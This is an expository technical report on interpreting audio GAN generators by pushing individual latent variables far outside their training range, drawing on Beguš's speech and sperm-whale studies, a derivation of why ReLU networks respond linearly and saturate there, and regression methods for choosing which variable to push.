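# Setting latent variables outside their training range to find what a generator has encoded

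## The procedure in outline and the terms it needs

A generator is a trained neural network that turns a list of input numbers into an output such as a sound or an image. Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, trained one on 5,463 short clips of English speech, and about 7% of its outputs contained the consonant [s]. Each of its hundred input numbers stayed between −1 and 1 during training. When Beguš set one of them to −25, 96 of 100 outputs contained an [s].

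Pushing an input number in this way can show what a generator has encoded. The input numbers have no labels, and reading the network's weights rarely reveals what a given input number does. Changing one number and listening to the result is more direct, and a large change often makes one property of the output dominate.

Each input number is a latent variable. Its training range is the interval of values it took during training, here −1 to 1, and an extreme value is one set outside that interval. A sweep is a series of outputs made by changing one latent variable in steps while the others stay fixed. An outcome is any measurable property of the output, such as the loudness of an [s] or the number of clicks in a generated whale call. A latent variable is entangled when it affects several outcomes, and disentangled when it mainly affects one.

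### Training a generator

Most of the generators in this line of work are generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Training involves two networks. The generator receives random numbers and produces, for example, a second of audio. The discriminator receives both real and generated recordings and outputs a score for how likely each one is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator, so that its scores separate real from generated more sharply, and adjusting the generator, so that its outputs score higher. With x for a real example, z for the latent variables, G for the generator and D for the discriminator, both adjustments act on one quantity:

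$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training updates the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator scores an example x at P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_G(x)), where P_data(x) and P_G(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated examples. If the generator matched the data perfectly, every score would be one half.

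The generator never receives a real recording. All its information about the data comes through the discriminator's scores. Training draws latent values only from the training range, so the discriminator never scores what the generator produces at a value outside it, such as −25.

In a plain GAN, every latent variable is a noise variable. Training draws its value at random and does not reward the generator for using it to encode information recoverable from the output. A property of the output may therefore depend on many latent variables together. In the speech network, Beguš traced [s] to at least seven.

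Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, added that pressure. They split the latent variables into noise and a code, which a further network, Q, must recover from the output alone. The quantity they wanted to raise is the mutual information between the code c and the output x,

$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c|x)$$

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before one sees the output and H(c|x) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is zero when the output carries no trace of the code, and equals H(c) when the output settles the code completely. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each code given an output, which is hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues therefore used a lower bound, L_I: the average log probability that Q assigns to the correct code, plus H(c). The bound can never exceed the true mutual information, and it gets tighter as Q's estimates improve. The full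 objective is V(D,G) − λL_I(G,Q), with λ a weight; the generator and Q minimise it while the discriminator maximises it.

On handwritten digits, with a code of ten possible values, the extra term quickly raised the bound to about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten and the most that such a code can carry. An ordinary GAN, trained without the term for comparison, showed little mutual information. Each code value in InfoGAN mostly produced one digit, although training had used no labels, and matching code values to digits classified the images with a 5% error rate. But the term rewards any property that Q can recover, so it makes the code informative without determining what the code represents, and someone has to find that out afterwards.

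### From images to raw audio

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced WaveGAN, which adapts the image generator DCGAN to one-dimensional audio. DCGAN enlarges a small grid of numbers layer by layer into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. WaveGAN replaces its 5-by-5 filters with filters that cover 25 consecutive values of a waveform, and each layer lengthens the signal fourfold. An added layer increases the output from 4,096 values to 16,384, slightly more than a second of audio at 16,000 values per second. To make training more reliable, WaveGAN also replaces the discriminator's real-or-generated probability with a score that helps to estimate the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The [s] network is a WaveGAN with one hundred noise variables and no code.

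*CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) combines WaveGAN with InfoGAN's idea of a code that can be recovered from the output. Each training round updates the discriminator five times, then the generator once using the discriminator's scores, then the generator and the Q-network together using the Q-network's errors. The Q-network receives only generated audio.

The two architectures differ in the form of the code. ciwGAN uses a one-hot code, in which exactly one variable is 1 and the rest are 0, so five variables distinguish five classes. fiwGAN uses a binary code, in which each variable can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ classes, and three bits are enough for eight words. No one assigns words to codes beforehand, and the network learns the association during training. In a ciwGAN trained on *oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year*, the association was strong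 for some words (98 of 100 outputs for one code were *rag*) and weak for others (about a quarter of the outputs for another code were *oily*).

Because words in a fiwGAN can share bits, a bit may represent part of a word. In the eight-word model, the codes for *ask*, *greasy* and *suit* had the same value on one bit, and so did the code for *dark*, whose final consonant often has an s-like hiss in the training recordings. Beguš put the probability of such a match by chance at about 8.6%, so the match is only a hint that the bit encodes [s]. Further support has to come from changing the bit and observing how the output changes.

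The training range is also harder to define for codes, because a fiwGAN's bits take only the values 0 and 1 in training. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a fiwGAN with five bits and 95 noise variables on sperm whale calls. They define the training range as −1 to 1 for the bits as well, since the noise variables covered that interval. A bit set to −1 therefore counts as inside the range even though the generator never received that value in training. Values above 1 are outside the range under either definition.

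Researchers first pushed variables this far in work on images. In *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014), Cheung, Bansal and colleagues used faces with labelled expressions to train an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a set of numbers and rebuilds it from them. They then varied the expression variables from −5 to 5, although their natural range was 0 to 1. In 2016, Chen and colleagues swept InfoGAN codes to twice their training limits. In 2020, Beguš used much larger values to identify latent variables in speech generators. The whale study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and, under the same title, in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026.

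### The six steps

The details vary between studies, but the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a latent variable. A code offers only a few candidates, and the experimenter can try each bit in turn. A network with a hundred noise variables calls for a search: Beguš labelled 3,800 outputs of the speech network for the presence of [s] and used regression to rank the variables by how well they predicted it.

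2. Set the variable to an extreme value and generate many outputs. The remaining noise variables keep ordinary random values; in the whale study the other bits stay at zero. No single value suits every generator. Published experiments have used 4.5, 12.5, 15 and −25, while a fiwGAN trained on more than 6,000 different English words produced unintelligible sound when Beguš pushed its code far outside the range.

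3. Sweep back through the training range, often as far as the opposite extreme. The sweep shows where the effect starts, whether it grows steadily, and whether it is still there at values the generator met in training. It also exposes saturation, the point beyond which a larger input no longer changes the output because the output has reached its limit. In the speech network at −25, for instance, the hiss of every [s] had reached the maximum amplitude.

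4. Measure the outcome at each setting. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean outcome at one setting minus the mean outcome at a baseline setting. The incremental causal effect (ICE) is the mean change in the outcome for a small increase in the latent variable, and it needs no baseline. For either measure, the same sets of noise values should recur at every setting, so that the chosen variable is the only thing that differs.

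5. Test for generator artifacts. These are effects at extreme values that come from the network's construction or from the measuring tool and have no counterpart in the training data. Generated whale calls get noisier as a bit rises, for example, and a program that counts clicks may count bursts of noise among them. Changing the program's settings, drawing new noise values and training a second network all help to rule this out.

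6. Check the finding on real data. The experimenter measures the same property in recordings of the speakers or animals themselves and looks for the variation that the generator's outputs suggested.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

A result such as "this variable encodes [s]" can mean several things. A writer can easily establish one of them and then write as though the others followed.

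(a) The variable changes the output at extreme values. Comparing outputs at the extreme value with ordinary outputs is enough to show this, and 96 in 100 against 7 in 100 leaves little doubt. The evidence is strictly experimental, because the experimenter sets the variable, which rules out a hidden common cause. It establishes a fact about one trained network.

(b) The variable controls the same property inside its training range. Testing this claim requires outputs generated from within that range, and the claim sometimes fails. Two variables in the speech network, numbers 41 and 98, often produced [s] when Beguš set them to 4.5 or −4.5, but the [s] disappeared within the interval from −1 to 1, and the regression had ranked both variables well below the leading seven. He left them out of the main analysis because training had probably not tied them to [s], and the sound could be a by-product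 of something else they encode. By contrast, with all seven leading variables at their training limits of 1 or −1, 73 of 100 outputs contained an [s] or something close to it.

(c) The property is a real factor of variation in the data. Beguš knew this in advance for the English clips, because he had assembled the training set and 533 of its clips began with [s]. A generator's outputs alone cannot establish it, because they sometimes contain things that are not in the data. The eight-word fiwGAN produced a few outputs that sounded like *start*, although none of its training words contains the sequence [st]. An English speaker can tell that *start* is a reasonable extension of the data, but no one can judge sperm whale calls this way by ear, so the evidence has to come from real recordings. The whale researchers did return to the recordings after their generator's outputs had drawn their attention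 to acoustic properties that earlier work had not considered significant.

(d) The property means something to the speakers or animals that produced the data. We know from linguistics, independently of the network, that [s] matters to English speakers because it distinguishes words such as *pit* and *spit*. We have no such background knowledge for whales. Beguš and colleagues state that their causal results hold inside the model and that they do not claim behavioural causation in whales. They do argue that a generator with only five bits will use them to encode properties that are important for producing convincing calls. That is a fair reason to investigate a property further, but "important" here means prominent in the recordings and easy for the Q-network to recover. Differences in body size between whales, or in equipment between recording trips, might meet both conditions without any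 whale attending to them. Evidence of meaning would have to come from the animals' behaviour, such as whether calls that differ in the property occur in different circumstances or draw different replies.

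## Why a generator still gives orderly output outside its training range

Beguš found that a generator still produces speech when a latent variable is set to a value such as −25, which training never covers, and proposed that the dependencies it learns between −1 and 1 extend beyond that interval. The network's arithmetic explains much of this result. A large value outweighs the other latent variables, the layers respond to it linearly, and the network's last operation caps the output. The same would happen in an untrained network, which limits what orderly output can show about the data.

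### One latent variable against ninety-nine others

A generator consists of layers of units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each latent variable by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases.

Take one such unit with 100 latent variables, all with weights of the same size *w* (their signs may differ), and draw each variable evenly from −1 to 1. One variable has a variance of 1/3, so the other 99 together add up to a sum with a standard deviation of

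$$w\sqrt{99/3} \approx 5.7w$$

Inside the training range, the remaining variable contributes at most *w*, or 0.17 of these standard deviations, so the sum hardly depends on it. At −25, it contributes 25*w*, or 4.4 standard deviations, which the other 99 variables together can rarely offset.

The sign of the sum matters most, because the next operation keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The table gives the chance that the sum has the same sign as the pushed variable's contribution. The third column assumes weights of equal size. The fourth assumes weights drawn from a normal distribution, so some units have almost no weight on the pushed variable, and the other variables still largely determine the sign of their sums.

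| Size of the pushed value | Contribution, in standard deviations of the rest | Same sign, equal weights | Same sign, normally distributed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 57% | 55% |
| 4.5 | 0.78 | 78% | 71% |
| 15 | 2.6 | 99.5% | 88% |
| 25 | 4.4 | over 99.99% | 93% |

(Own calculations, which treat the sum of the other 99 variables as normally distributed and leave out the biases.)

When a latent variable is set to 15 or 25, it determines whether most units in the first layer are on or off, so the same units are on in nearly every output.

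Trained weights differ in size from one latent variable to another. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, compared the average size of each latent variable's weights in a ciwGAN trained on nine words. Each of the nine code variables had larger weights than any of the 91 noise variables. A variable with weights twice as large as the rest needs only half the value to contribute the same amount to the sum, so a value that has little effect on a noise variable's contribution may be more than enough for a code variable.

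### Straight lines far from the training range

The sum then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is an affine function of its input, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how the possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions with flat sides, with the network applying one affine function in each. This includes networks with convolutional layers, because those layers are also linear maps. The paper then shows that a point moving outward from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, which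 means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so the point cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it can change regions only a finite number of times.

The same proof works for a line that starts elsewhere, including the line along which an experimenter moves one latent variable while the other 99 stay fixed. It doesn't show what the final straight line looks like or how much the other variables still matter. The following derivation, done for this report, shows both.

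Let *f* be the generator without its final capping operation, *z* an ordinary random draw of the latent variables, and *e* a list with 1 in the position of the pushed variable and 0 everywhere else. Pushing by an amount *t* gives the input *z* + *te*. With weights *W* and biases *b*, the sums in the first layer are

$$W(z + te) + b = t\left[We + \frac{Wz + b}{t}\right]$$

For any positive *t*, ReLU(*tx*) = *t* ReLU(*x*), so the factor *t* passes through the switches and reaches the second layer intact. There it comes out in front again, at the price of dividing that layer's biases by *t*. Repeating this for every layer gives

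$$\frac{f(z + te;\, b)}{t} = f\left(e + \frac{z}{t};\, \frac{b}{t}\right)$$

where *b* now stands for all the biases in the network. As *t* grows, *z*/*t* and *b*/*t* both shrink to zero, and

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{f(z + te)}{t} = f_0(e)$$

Here *f*₀ is the same network with every bias removed. The random draw *z* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same whatever values the other variables have. Because the response also becomes exactly straight at some point, beyond that point

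$$f(z + te) = t\,f_0(e) + c(z)$$

The other variables still contribute through *c*(*z*), but this contribution has stopped growing, while the first term grows with every further step.

In an audio generator, *f*₀(*e*) is a waveform, with one value for each moment of the output. Each latent variable has one such waveform for positive values and another for negative values, and the two need not be mirror images because different units are active. Moving the variable further in either direction makes the corresponding fixed waveform louder until it drowns out the rest, which is why one property of the output so often dominates.

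In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how far outside the training range a network's response becomes a straight line, using networks that predict a single number. For a two-layer ReLU network of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps, they proved that the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε, so halving the remaining error takes roughly twice the distance. In experiments on ordinary networks of various depths and widths, they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The fit always had an R² above 0.99, meaning the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The predictions became straight almost as soon as the inputs left the range. A GAN generator trains on a discriminator's scores instead of on correct answers, so its response may take longer to straighten.

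A ReLU network continues the straight line whether or not it is correct. In the same experiments, ReLU networks that had learned a quadratic, a cosine or a square root inside the training range predicted it poorly outside. Networks with tanh units continued a tanh curve well if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other curves. A network's output far outside its training range therefore depends on its type of unit as well as its data.

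Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin, but made much larger errors when one input had been constant or some inputs had been only positive or only negative. Noise variables drawn between −1 and 1 cover every direction. A fiwGAN's bits are only ever 0 or 1 in training, so by analogy, training gives less support for setting a bit to a large negative value than to a large positive one.

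### WaveGAN's layers and the final cap

WaveGAN, on which the speech and whale generators build, meets the conditions of the derivation. According to Donahue and colleagues' layer list, its first layer is fully connected, so every latent variable feeds every unit. This layer produces 16,384 numbers, arranged as 16 time steps with 1,024 channels, where a channel is one series of values over time. Four transposed convolutions follow, each of which inserts zeros between the existing time steps and runs trained filters over the result. They lengthen the signal to 64, 256, 1,024 and then 4,096 steps, while reducing the channels to 512, 256, 128 and then 64. A fifth transposed convolution produces the 16,384 values of the waveform.

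Inserting zeros and filtering are both linear. ReLU follows every layer except the last, and all layers have biases. After the last layer comes tanh, a function that leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1: tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995. If *gᵢ* is the value of *f*₀(*e*) at moment *i*, the finished waveform at that moment is

$$\tanh(t\,g_i + c_i(z))$$

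once the response has become straight. For a large enough push, this is practically 1 wherever *gᵢ* is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, whatever the other variables are. The output has saturated. The flattening of the loudness of [s] at strongly negative values fits this.

The argument does not apply at moments where *gᵢ* is zero, for example because all the units that feed it are off. Pushing the latent variable further then has no effect at that moment, and the output still depends on the random draw through *cᵢ*(*z*). The same is true in practice when *gᵢ* is very small, at any value an experimenter is likely to use. Parts of a sound can therefore stay quiet, or keep varying, next to a part that has saturated.

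Networks that normalise their inputs are another exception. If the first step scales the list of latent variables to a fixed length, then the scaled version of *z* + *te* approaches a fixed point in the direction of *e* as *t* grows. The effect of the other variables still shrinks toward zero, but the output levels off and the biases keep their influence.

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's average over a batch of examples and divides by the spread. When the network uses averages stored from training, this is one more affine operation and the derivation still holds. When the network computes them from a batch in which the variable has the same extreme value in every example, the subtraction removes the shift that the examples share and the division cancels any remaining growth. Pushing a variable very far could then have little visible effect. The image generator DCGAN has batch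 normalisation, but Donahue and colleagues removed it from WaveGAN.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two latent variables and two ReLU units is enough to follow the whole process (own example). The experimenter pushes *t*, while *s* stands for the random draw of everything else:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.5t + 0.3s)$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-0.2t + 0.8s + 0.1)$$

$$\text{output} = \tanh(0.6h_1 - 0.9h_2)$$

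The table compares two draws, *s* = 0.5 and *s* = −0.5.

| *t* | Before tanh, *s* = 0.5 | Before tanh, *s* = −0.5 | Output, *s* = 0.5 | Output, *s* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 4.59 | 4.41 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| −15 | −3.15 | −2.43 | −0.996 | −0.985 |

One output is nearly twice the other at *t* = 1, the edge of the training range, but at *t* = 15 no listener could tell them apart.

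The formula predicts this result. Removing the only bias and setting *t* = 1 and *s* = 0 gives *h*₁ = 0.5 and *h*₂ = 0, so the value before tanh has a limiting slope of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. From *t* = 2.5 onwards, the second unit is off for both draws, and the value before tanh is exactly 0.3*t* + 0.18*s*. The values for the two draws stay 0.18 apart as *t* increases, but tanh compresses that gap to almost nothing. Pushing *t* in the negative direction switches the first unit off and the second on. The slope there has a magnitude of 0.18 instead of 0.3, so the output approaches its limit more slowly.

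The example also shows that behaviour inside the training range can differ from behaviour outside it. The draw with *s* = −0.5 gives the higher output at *t* = 1 but the lower one at *t* = 5, and its output is exactly zero from *t* = −1 to *t* = 0.3. An experimenter who had only the results at *t* = 15 would conclude that *t* raises the output strongly and reliably, and would miss that *t* has no effect on some draws over much of the training range.

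### What agreement between outputs is worth

The steps above don't depend on the network being trained. A generator with random weights also has a waveform *f*₀(*e*) for each latent variable, and setting that variable to an extreme value makes the waveform dominate the output. So if a hundred outputs with different noise values all share a property at an extreme setting, their agreement is not evidence that the property matters in the data.

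Classifiers show the same effect, and their mistake is easy to see. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% as its input moves away in almost any direction, whether or not the input resembles anything in that class. The step that turns scores into probabilities has the same role as tanh in a generator. In their experiments, a classifier trained on handwritten digits gave up to 99.60% confidence to grey-scale photographs unrelated to digits. The proof requires unbounded inputs, and image pixels have a fixed range, but an experimenter can set a latent variable to any value.

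This effect comes from the network's design. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples. Far from the data, the confidence of a radial basis function classifier falls to an even split between the classes. By the same formula, a generator with only such units before its tanh would fade to silence as its latent values moved far outside the training range. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU units and adds an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the training data. WaveGAN has no such safeguard, so its output doesn't show when a latent value lies outside the training range.

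Even untrained audio generators produce some regular acoustic structure. Donahue and colleagues randomly initialised WaveGAN's weights 1,000 times, sent single impulses into the first convolutional layer, and averaged the frequency content of the outputs. The average had sharp peaks at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, the rates at which successive layers produce values. The trained networks' output often had a matching hum close to the musical note B. An experimenter who measures frequency peaks at an extreme latent setting could easily mistake these peaks for a property of the training recordings.

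Training determines the content of the dominant waveform. Random weights also give every latent variable some fixed waveform, but nothing makes that waveform an [s]. The training data is therefore needed to explain why 96 of 100 outputs at −25 agree on a speech sound, but not why they agree at all. Setting the same latent variable to the same value in an untrained copy of the generator gives an idea of how much order to expect from the design alone.

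Even when a waveform's content comes from training, it reflects only part of what the generator has learned. The limit drops every bias, and biases help set the point at which each unit switches on. Within the training range, these switching points can determine whether a variable has any effect, as in the small network above.

### An [s] taking shape across the layers

The theory predicts that pushing a latent variable outside its training range should amplify a fixed pattern at every layer. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) looked inside the speech network described earlier during a sweep. They moved latent variable 11, which produces [s] at −25, from −15 to 5 in steps of 2 and held the other 99 fixed. At each convolutional layer, they averaged all the channels after ReLU, which reduces hundreds of series to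 one curve over time.

In the first convolutional layer, which has 64 time steps, the change appeared as four spikes that grew as the variable became more negative, while the rest of the curve changed little. In the second layer, the spikes became a more detailed pattern where the hiss would be, and in the third, the hiss began to separate from the vowel. The fourth layer showed all the main parts of the syllable, which are the hiss, the silence of the following consonant, and the regular vibration of the vowel. Throughout, a more negative value mainly amplified the hiss.

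A straight-line response looks like steady growth in a fixed set of spikes. The plots are only a visual check and do not measure slopes. They also illustrate the exception for moments with little or no slope, since the silence and the vowel are still there at −15, next to a much louder [s].

Averaging could hide channels that behave differently from the rest, so Beguš and Zhou also examined channels separately. They generated 500 outputs at −15 and 500 at 15 and sorted the fourth layer's channels into two groups by their average activity. One group was active almost only during the [s], while the other was active during the rest of the syllable as well. Individual channels were erratic and could respond to different properties in different outputs, but the averages fairly represented the general pattern.

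The averaged curves correspond to measurable properties of the sound. In 25 randomly generated outputs, the length of the vowel in the fourth layer accounted for 97% of the variation in its length in the finished audio. Pitch and loudness matched less closely, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.62.

A second generator showed the order in which these properties arise. It was a ciwGAN trained on 996 words with and without reduplication, which copies the first syllable, as when *para* becomes *papara*. The table gives the correlation between each layer and the finished audio.

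| Convolutional layer | Loudness | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Part of the reason is that a series of values can represent a vibration directly only if it has at least two values per cycle. The second layer has 256 values for about a second of sound, so it cannot directly represent anything faster than about 128 Hz, and the pitch of many voices is higher than that. In a deeper generator with nine intermediate layers, trained on 508 words from audiobook recordings, the match in pitch again weakened with distance from the output, from 0.85 in the ninth layer to 0.15 in the sixth.

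A latent variable first affects the coarse timing and loudness of a sound, and later filters add the fine structure. Setting the variable outside its training range amplifies this rough outline, which the filters still turn into a hiss or a vowel.

When Beguš and Zhou moved the reduplication code from 0 to 2, two vowel-like stretches emerged with a consonant between them, but the spikes in the first layer were less clear-cut than those for [s]. Copying a syllable means adding a stretch of sound that depends on the rest of the word, which is harder to represent with a few fixed spikes than a burst of noise is.

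### A separate weight matrix for each latent variable

Only the first layer has weights that belong to a single latent variable. In WaveGAN and ciwGAN, each variable has 16,384 such weights, arranged in a matrix of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps. Šegedin and Beguš describe the layer's output as the sum of 100 such matrices, each multiplied by the value of its latent variable, plus the biases. Setting a variable to 15 therefore adds 15 times its matrix to this layer's output.

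Each matrix has the same layout as the layer's normal output, so it can be fed into the convolutional layers in place of that output. Šegedin and Beguš did this for their nine-word generator. Each code variable's matrix produced a different recognisable word. The matrices of the nine noise variables with the largest weights produced no recognisable words.

This experiment comes close to the limit in the derivation. In both, the other 99 variables and the first layer's biases have no effect, leaving only the chosen variable's weights. The later layers keep their biases in the experiment, but a very large value of the variable makes those negligible too. In training, the convolutional layers never receive one variable's weights alone, so Šegedin and Beguš treat the sounds from the noise variables as only an approximation of what those variables add to a normal output.

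The time layout is visible in the weights. The training words occupied roughly the first half of each recording, and the codes' largest weights fell in the corresponding time steps. Šegedin and Beguš found 12 time steps across the nine matrices that each produced only a vowel when fed into the convolutional layers without the other steps. Vowels made with a high tongue position, as in *greasy*, tended to have similar weights in different words, and these differed from the weights of low vowels.

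The same time steps also contained an [s]. Three adjacent places filled with any combination of the step for the vowel of *suit* and the step for the second vowel of *greasy*, including three copies of the *suit* step, produced an [s] followed by a vowel. When Šegedin and Beguš kept only 64 channels at a time and set the others to zero, some groups produced only hiss, some only a vowel, and some both.

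Setting a latent variable to an extreme value multiplies the whole matrix, so the experimenter cannot amplify the vowel without also amplifying the [s]. Which of them dominates the output depends on the size of their weights and on how the later filters combine them. An entangled variable remains entangled even if one of its effects is stronger than the others at extreme values.

The later convolutional filters also contribute to the orderly output. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every moment, so it can learn which sounds follow each other but not where in the recording a word begins. The first layer fixes those positions. To separate the two contributions, Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, trained each ciwGAN on six synthetic words, then bypassed the first layer and fed random numbers into the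 convolutional layers.

With the usual 1,024 channels, random numbers gave nearly the same output each time, with almost no speech in it. When Šegedin narrowed the first layer to 8 channels before training, random numbers gave varied sequences of speech-like sounds. These sequences followed a rule of the training words. In one set of words, [s] never came directly before a vowel, and generators trained on that set left a longer gap between [s] and the vowel than generators trained on words without the restriction. Bypassing the first layer did not detectably change this difference.

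The failure with 1,024 channels matters more for extreme values, because the speech network's first layer has that width. Its convolutional layers are therefore unlikely to turn just any strong input into speech. When setting a variable to −25 produces a clear [s] rather than featureless noise, the [s] most likely comes from that variable's weight matrix, which training has shaped into a pattern that the later layers can turn into speech.

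## Finding which latent variable to push

A generator with a trained code has only a few latent variables to try, such as the five bits of the whale network. If a generator has a hundred noise variables, the experimenter has to find candidates first. Beguš's search of his speech network is the most complete example.

### Labelling a sample of outputs

The network's training clips come from TIMIT, a corpus of 6,300 sentences from 630 American speakers. Each clip is the start of a word in which *p*, *t* or *k* comes before a vowel, and in 9.8% of the clips an [s] comes first, as in *spit*. Beguš chose the presence of [s] as the outcome because it was the most prominent feature of the data. He generated 3,800 outputs with all 100 latent variables drawn at random from the training range, and labelled each output by hand. He found an [s] in 271 of them (7.13%).

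Hand labelling needs a rule for borderline cases. The puff of air after a *t* can resemble an [s], especially before certain vowels, but Beguš did not count it as one. Counting it might have led the search to variables that control the *t*. He counted an [s] with no vowel after it and an [s] directly before a vowel, although the training clips contain neither.

### Ranking the variables by regression

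The labelled sample is a table with 3,800 rows, each holding 100 latent values and a yes or no. Logistic regression relates the two:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_{100} z_{100}$$

Here *p* is the probability that an output contains an [s], *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀ are the latent variables, and each β is a slope to estimate. The size of a variable's slope determines its rank, and the sign shows which direction to push it. Since the latent values are independent random draws, the regression can separate their effects fairly cleanly.

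The equation is linear in each variable, so a variable that produced [s] at both ends of its range but never in the middle would have a slope near zero and rank low. Beguš therefore started with generalised additive models, which replace each term β*z* with a smooth curve fitted to the data.

A hundred curves fitted to 271 positive cases can easily follow chance patterns. To see whether the ranking depended on the curves' flexibility, Beguš compared six models that restricted it in different ways. The table shows the five for which he listed an AIC, a score that adds a complexity penalty to a measure of misfit. Lower scores are better.

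| Model | Effect of each variable | Variables in the model | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Curve | 100 | 1018.4 |
| Modified | Curve, with a penalty that can flatten it completely | 100 | 1031.0 |
| Excluded | Curve | 62 | 1008.2 |
| Linear | Straight line | 100 | 1036.0 |
| Linear excluded | Straight line | 77 | 1007.1 |

Curves fit better than lines when all 100 variables were included, but about equally well once Beguš removed the variables that contributed least. The models ranked the variables similarly, with 5, 11, 14, 26, 29, 49 and 74 at the top and a clear drop after them.

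The preprint's supplement adds two methods. Lasso regression, which shrinks weak slopes to zero, selected the same seven variables. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, also ranked those seven highest by one of its two measures of importance. The other measure put variable 5 eighth and variable 74 eighteenth, but the forest misclassified 74% of the outputs that contained an [s], so Beguš gave the forest less weight.

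The fitted curve was nearly straight for five of the seven variables and bent only moderately for the other two. This matters for the next step because a single slope can summarise a variable's effect only if the effect keeps the same direction. An effect that is still growing at the edge of the training range also gives some reason to expect more growth beyond it. If the probability of [s] peaked at 0.3 and then fell, pushing the variable to 15 would make little sense.

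The seven slopes range from 1.27 to 1.37 in size, so moving one variable from its unfavourable limit to its favourable one multiplies the odds of an [s] by 13 to 15. Those odds start low, so setting one of the seven to its favourable limit, with the other 99 variables left random, should raise the rate of [s] from 7% to only about 12% (own calculation from the published slopes and intercept, assuming the sum of the other variables' effects is normally distributed).

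### Two tests with new outputs

Beguš used the regressions only to find candidate variables, then tested them by generating new outputs. In the first test, he set each of the seven variables to 1 or −1, whichever favoured [s], and left the other 93 random. Of 100 outputs, 73 contained an [s] or something close to it. The same calculation as above predicts about 80, so the regression was fairly accurate for a combination of values that random sampling almost never produces.

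This result shows that the seven variables have a joint effect at values inside the training range. It does not show that each one contributes, since six could produce a high rate while the seventh had no effect. A single variable reaches a comparable rate only at values far outside the range, such as −15.

For the second test, Beguš set 31 variables, one at a time, to 4.5 or −4.5. He chose the 25 with the highest regression estimates and, to include weak candidates, six more by taking every fifth variable further down the ranking. At 100 outputs per variable, this meant labelling another 3,100. He used the same random values for the remaining variables in all 31 sets.

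The share of outputs with [s] rose with the regression estimate. Beguš fitted a beta regression, which models proportions, and found β = 1.44 with p below 0.0001. On the usual log-odds scale, raising the estimate by one corresponds to about four times the odds of [s]. Some of the weaker candidates, such as variables 4, 7, 9 and 90, left the rate close to the 7.13% of random outputs.

He also found that the plain linear model with all 100 variables had predicted these rates best of the six models, though it has the worst AIC in the table. Thirty-one data points are too few to prefer that model in general, but the result is a reason not to choose a model by AIC alone. The model that best fits the labelled sample may not give a good ranking of which variables to push.

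Beguš also found the outputs for variable 14 difficult to classify, because their noise was somewhere between an [s] and the puff of air after a *t*. A clearer [s] appeared when the variable was set nearer to 2.5, so the count at 4.5 is a poor measure of how strongly this variable affects [s].

### How many outputs to label

The number of outputs that contain the property matters more than the total number of outputs. Beguš had 271 such outputs for 100 variables, or fewer than three per variable, while a common rule of thumb in statistics is ten. He acknowledged the number was low but thought more data would hardly change the result.

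The published standard errors, about 0.17 to 0.18, support him on the group of seven, because each slope is more than seven times its standard error. They do not support any order within the group, because the largest and smallest slopes differ by less than one standard error.

A much smaller sample would have failed here. With 500 labelled outputs, about 36 would contain an [s], and the standard errors would grow to roughly 0.48. Among a hundred variables with no effect, the largest slope would then typically be about 1.3 by chance, as large as the slopes of the seven variables with real effects (own calculation).

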